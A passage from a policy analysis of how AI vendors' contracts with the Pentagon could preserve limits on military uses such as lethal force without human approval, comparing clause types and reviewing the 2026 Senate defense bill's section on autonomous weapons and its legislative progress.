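In September 2003, the consortium's pipeline company responded with the BTC Human Rights Undertaking, a legally binding promise to limit its own use of the agreements. It promised not to seek compensation in a way that would prevent a government from doing what its treaties on human rights, labor, health, safety or the environment reasonably required. The promise covers whichever treaties are in force at the time, so its protection can grow as governments join new ones. But if Turkey demanded better leak detection than any treaty required, the company could still claim compensation under the original clause.

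John Ruggie, the UN special representative behind Shemberg's survey of stabilization clauses, later wrote general, non-binding guidance for negotiators. His *Principles for Responsible Contracts*, which he presented to the UN Human Rights Council in 2011, contains ten principles. Under the one on stabilization, protections for investors shouldn't interfere with a state's genuine, non-discriminatory efforts to meet its human rights obligations. Under another, the parties should disclose the contract's terms unless they have a compelling reason not to.

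### When the frozen rule protects the public

The danger to families beside the pipeline was that the contract would keep weak rules in place. A contract that requires human approval protects families near a military target, who would lose that protection if the government dropped the requirement. Amnesty's main criticism therefore doesn't apply to the content of such a restriction, because the vendor isn't asking the state to pay for protecting people.

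Criticism of how the parties make these contracts does carry over. The people most affected don't take part in the negotiations, can't enforce the contract and may never be able to read it. Governments have better reasons to keep a military contract secret than a pipeline agreement, but an enemy would learn very little from a sentence requiring a person to approve attacks.

A rule that protects people today may not protect them later. Suppose tests in 2029 show that 4% of strikes with human approval hit civilians by mistake, compared with 2% when a well-tested weapon acts alone. More civilians would then die if the contract kept requiring human approval. Nobody knows whether autonomous weapons will become that reliable, but a vendor that wants to protect civilians should allow the rule to be revised if the evidence changes. A vendor could also use the same kind of clause for other reasons,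 such as keeping its model out of a war it opposed.

A pure freeze could even shut out stricter rules. The Senate's draft defense bill would require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they selected their targets. If that became law, a vendor whose contract applied only the rules of February 2026 could use the freeze much as a mining company would, by arguing that it didn't have to build in the record-keeping or by charging extra for it.

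### Alternatives to a freeze

A floor sets a minimum standard and lets stricter rules apply on top of it:

> "The Department will follow the law and policy in force when it uses the system. On human approval, testing and the power to stop an attack, it will also meet standards no less protective than those in Annex A, dated 28 February 2026."

Senator Adam Schiff's June 2026 bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), uses a similar technique. It would require AI in the weapons it covers to be "consistent with, but not limited to" two Pentagon documents on responsible AI, "as in effect on January 1, 2025." The Pentagon could add to those documents but couldn't lower the statutory standard by rewriting them.

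It can be difficult to decide what counts as "less protective." If a new directive drops one senior review but doubles the testing, the Pentagon could argue that the new rules are at least as safe overall. The sample clause avoids part of this problem by listing three subjects, so extra testing wouldn't make up for the loss of human approval. The annex also has to contain the protection to begin with. A floor set at the text of the 2023 directive, for example, wouldn't require anyone to approve individual attacks.

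A duty to renegotiate leaves more to the parties:

> "If a change in law or policy affects a use that this agreement restricts, the parties will negotiate in good faith for 60 days. The restriction continues unless both agree in writing to change it."

The second sentence matters most because, without it, the Pentagon could attend 60 days of meetings and then argue that the restriction had lapsed. The parties could instead let an arbitrator rewrite the contract, as Esso's agreement in Nigeria did. That works tolerably for dividing oil revenue, but here a private arbitrator would decide when the military needs human approval, which is harder to defend democratically than either side's position.

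With notice and a right to leave, the vendor accepts that the rules may change but gets a chance to respond first:

> "The Department will give the vendor 60 days' notice before it changes or waives a policy listed in Annex B for any use of the system. The vendor may then withdraw the system from that use, or end the agreement, without penalty."

Existing law gives vendors nothing like this. A provision Congress enacted, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees about any waiver of Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive." The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it is expected to last. But it can come up to 30 days after the waiver, and the secretary may put details in a classified annex. The requirement also covers only waivers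 under the directive, so the Pentagon might argue that it doesn't apply if the new Barrier Removal Board waives a testing rule under its own authority.

Schiff's bill would require the Pentagon to publish revisions to the two AI documents at least 30 days before they take effect. Advance notice works poorly for urgent waivers and secret programs, so for those cases a contract might let the Pentagon give shorter notice to the vendor's security-cleared staff. Vendors won't learn from any notice clause that officials have quietly reinterpreted a policy without changing its text. If a vendor can withdraw on short notice, the Pentagon will again fear losing a system during an operation, so officials may accept a right to leave only if the vendor keeps supplying the model through a handover period.

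Short terms are the simplest option:

> "This agreement ends after 12 months. Neither party may extend it without a new signed agreement."

The clause deals well with the objection about future administrations, since a new one would be bound by its predecessor's terms for at most a year. It also lets both sides regularly review new evidence on reliability. Unlike an option year, it allows the vendor as well as the government to leave. But every renewal gives the Pentagon another chance to insist on "any lawful use," and a vendor whose rivals have caught up will have less leverage each time.

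The table tests these clauses against looser rules, stricter rules, a ban on vendors' own limits, and an order to supply the product.

| Clause | Rules loosen | Rules tighten | Government bars vendors' limits | Government compels supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | The old minimum still applies | The stricter rule applies too | Survives a new policy, but the Pentagon can terminate and a statute could void it | Little protection |
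| Duty to renegotiate, with the restriction continuing | The restriction stays until the vendor agrees to change it | The parties can add the new rule | Gives the vendor time but not much leverage | Little protection |
| Notice and a right to leave | The vendor can leave before the change affects its model | Seldom needed | The vendor can leave before it has to accept new terms | The order could override the right to leave |
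| Short term | Limits how long the vendor must accept the change | The parties can update the terms at renewal | The Pentagon can demand new terms at renewal | Expiry doesn't prevent a new order |

A vendor could combine a floor with advance notice and a term of one or two years. The floor would keep the restriction in place if the law changed, and the short term would stop it from outlasting its justification. Neither would offer much protection against government compulsion.

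A vendor that takes the democratic objection seriously could also add that the restriction ends "if Congress enacts a statute that expressly authorizes the restricted use." A new directive or presidential memorandum would not be enough to end it. Because Congress might authorize a use the vendor considers dangerous, the vendor would probably also want a right to leave the contract.

### What the Senate bill would require

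A statute can do something that no vendor's contract can, which is to bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it uses.

The most detailed proposal to get through a committee in 2026 is section 1647 of the Senate's annual defense bill, printed in full in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). It mostly follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft, according to the Arms Control Association. The section would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy," with appropriate human oversight, so it isn't hostile to autonomous weapons.

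O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Senator Mark Kelly with adding a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, which the bill defines as the ability to understand the situation, supervise the weapon and intervene or stop it. But the bill requires the ability to intervene only "when appropriate given system design." The Pentagon could argue that this exempts a drone designed to fight without a radio link.

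The bill also sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment," which are really levels of risk. Level 1 covers weapons that would pose little or no danger to people if they failed, and Level 2 covers the rest. The level determines how much testing a weapon needs, but the bill doesn't specify what a person has to do at either level. Like the directive, the bill would let a weapon attack without anyone approving each target.

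The bill goes further than the directive in some other ways. It expressly covers AI that helps validate a target or decide whether to attack, so it would probably apply even to a language model in a data center far from any weapon. That is somewhat arguable, because the exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." The Pentagon would also have to repeat its review of each system every three years and keep a central record of failures and near misses.

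The bill's review process would be weaker in one way than the current one. It would replace the directive's three senior approvers with one official, either the under secretary for research and engineering or someone else the defense secretary picks. That official would handle both reviews and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy would have no required role. The bill also relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut by two thirds.

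Section 1647 would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for three purposes:

- deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
- monitoring or profiling people in the United States, or analyzing information about them, in ways the Constitution doesn't permit
- using lethal force through an autonomous weapon without appropriate levels of human judgment

The nuclear ban is the clearest, although it wouldn't cover choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid. The surveillance ban has an exception for activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law," so it adds little to rules that already bind the Pentagon. The surveillance wording that OpenAI first published had much the same weakness. The ban on lethal force depends on the word "appropriate," as the directive does.

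Schiff's bill was stricter on weapons. A designated commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force." An unmanned weapon that lost its connection couldn't choose and attack targets that an operator hadn't already selected. That restriction would rule out some of the weapons militaries most want against an enemy who jams their signals, which helps explain why a committee that favors autonomous weapons might prefer the looser text.

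The Senate bill's section on autonomous weapons neither protects nor forbids vendors' use restrictions. Another section would require the Pentagon to put more models, from a wider range of companies, on its GenAI.mil platform. Each vendor would then be easier to replace, so one company's refusal would be less likely to work like a national ban, but that company would also have less leverage when it asks for a restriction.

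### Where the bill stands

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The full Senate hasn't passed it. On 14 July, a motion to begin debate received 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against.

The legislative news site Legis1 reported that Democrats refused to treat the bill as normal business while President Trump continued a military conflict without authorization from Congress, so AI doesn't seem to have been the reason. The Senate had taken no further formal steps by 1 September.

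The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but the Arms Control Association describes it as less specific and more deferential. If the House's approach prevails, Pentagon officials will keep the power to set the rules. The House also attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, which adds another point of dispute for senators.

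In August, My Military Benefits' *House Passes 2027 NDAA, Senate Next* (2026) reported informal talks between the two chambers. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include limits on military AI.

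As of early December 2026, Congress doesn't appear to have enacted a final version of the bill. Delay is normal, since these bills have on average become law 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so it will probably pass some version. Section 1647 is much less certain to be included, because negotiators can drop or rewrite any provision on which the two chambers differ.

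### What Congress could still undo

Even if section 1647 becomes law, a later Congress could repeal it, and the annual defense bill would provide an opportunity to do so every year. The draft describes itself as "temporary in nature" until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. It sets no expiry date or test of maturity, so this wording wouldn't end the requirements by itself, but officials could cite it whenever they wanted to loosen them.

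The draft also has a broad emergency provision, rather than a formal waiver for urgent military need like the directive's. Under this provision, nothing in the draft is to prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a national security crisis, conflict or war. Officials would be most tempted to skip a review at those times. A careful lawyer could argue that the provision only rejects unnecessary delay, but Pentagon lawyers would interpret it first.

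The Pentagon could change some of the statute's content without any vote. The legal reviews the statute requires would follow several Pentagon directives "or successor" versions, so the Pentagon could alter those reviews by reissuing the directives. Schiff's dated references avoid this problem for the documents they cover.

Congress could instead forbid vendors to restrict lawful military use. The democratic objection to a company's limits would then be strongest, because elected lawmakers would have considered and decided the question. The Senate committee debated and approved the current draft in closed session, so the process was less open than that argument suggests. But the text is public, and repealing it would take another vote in both chambers, whereas the deputy secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress.
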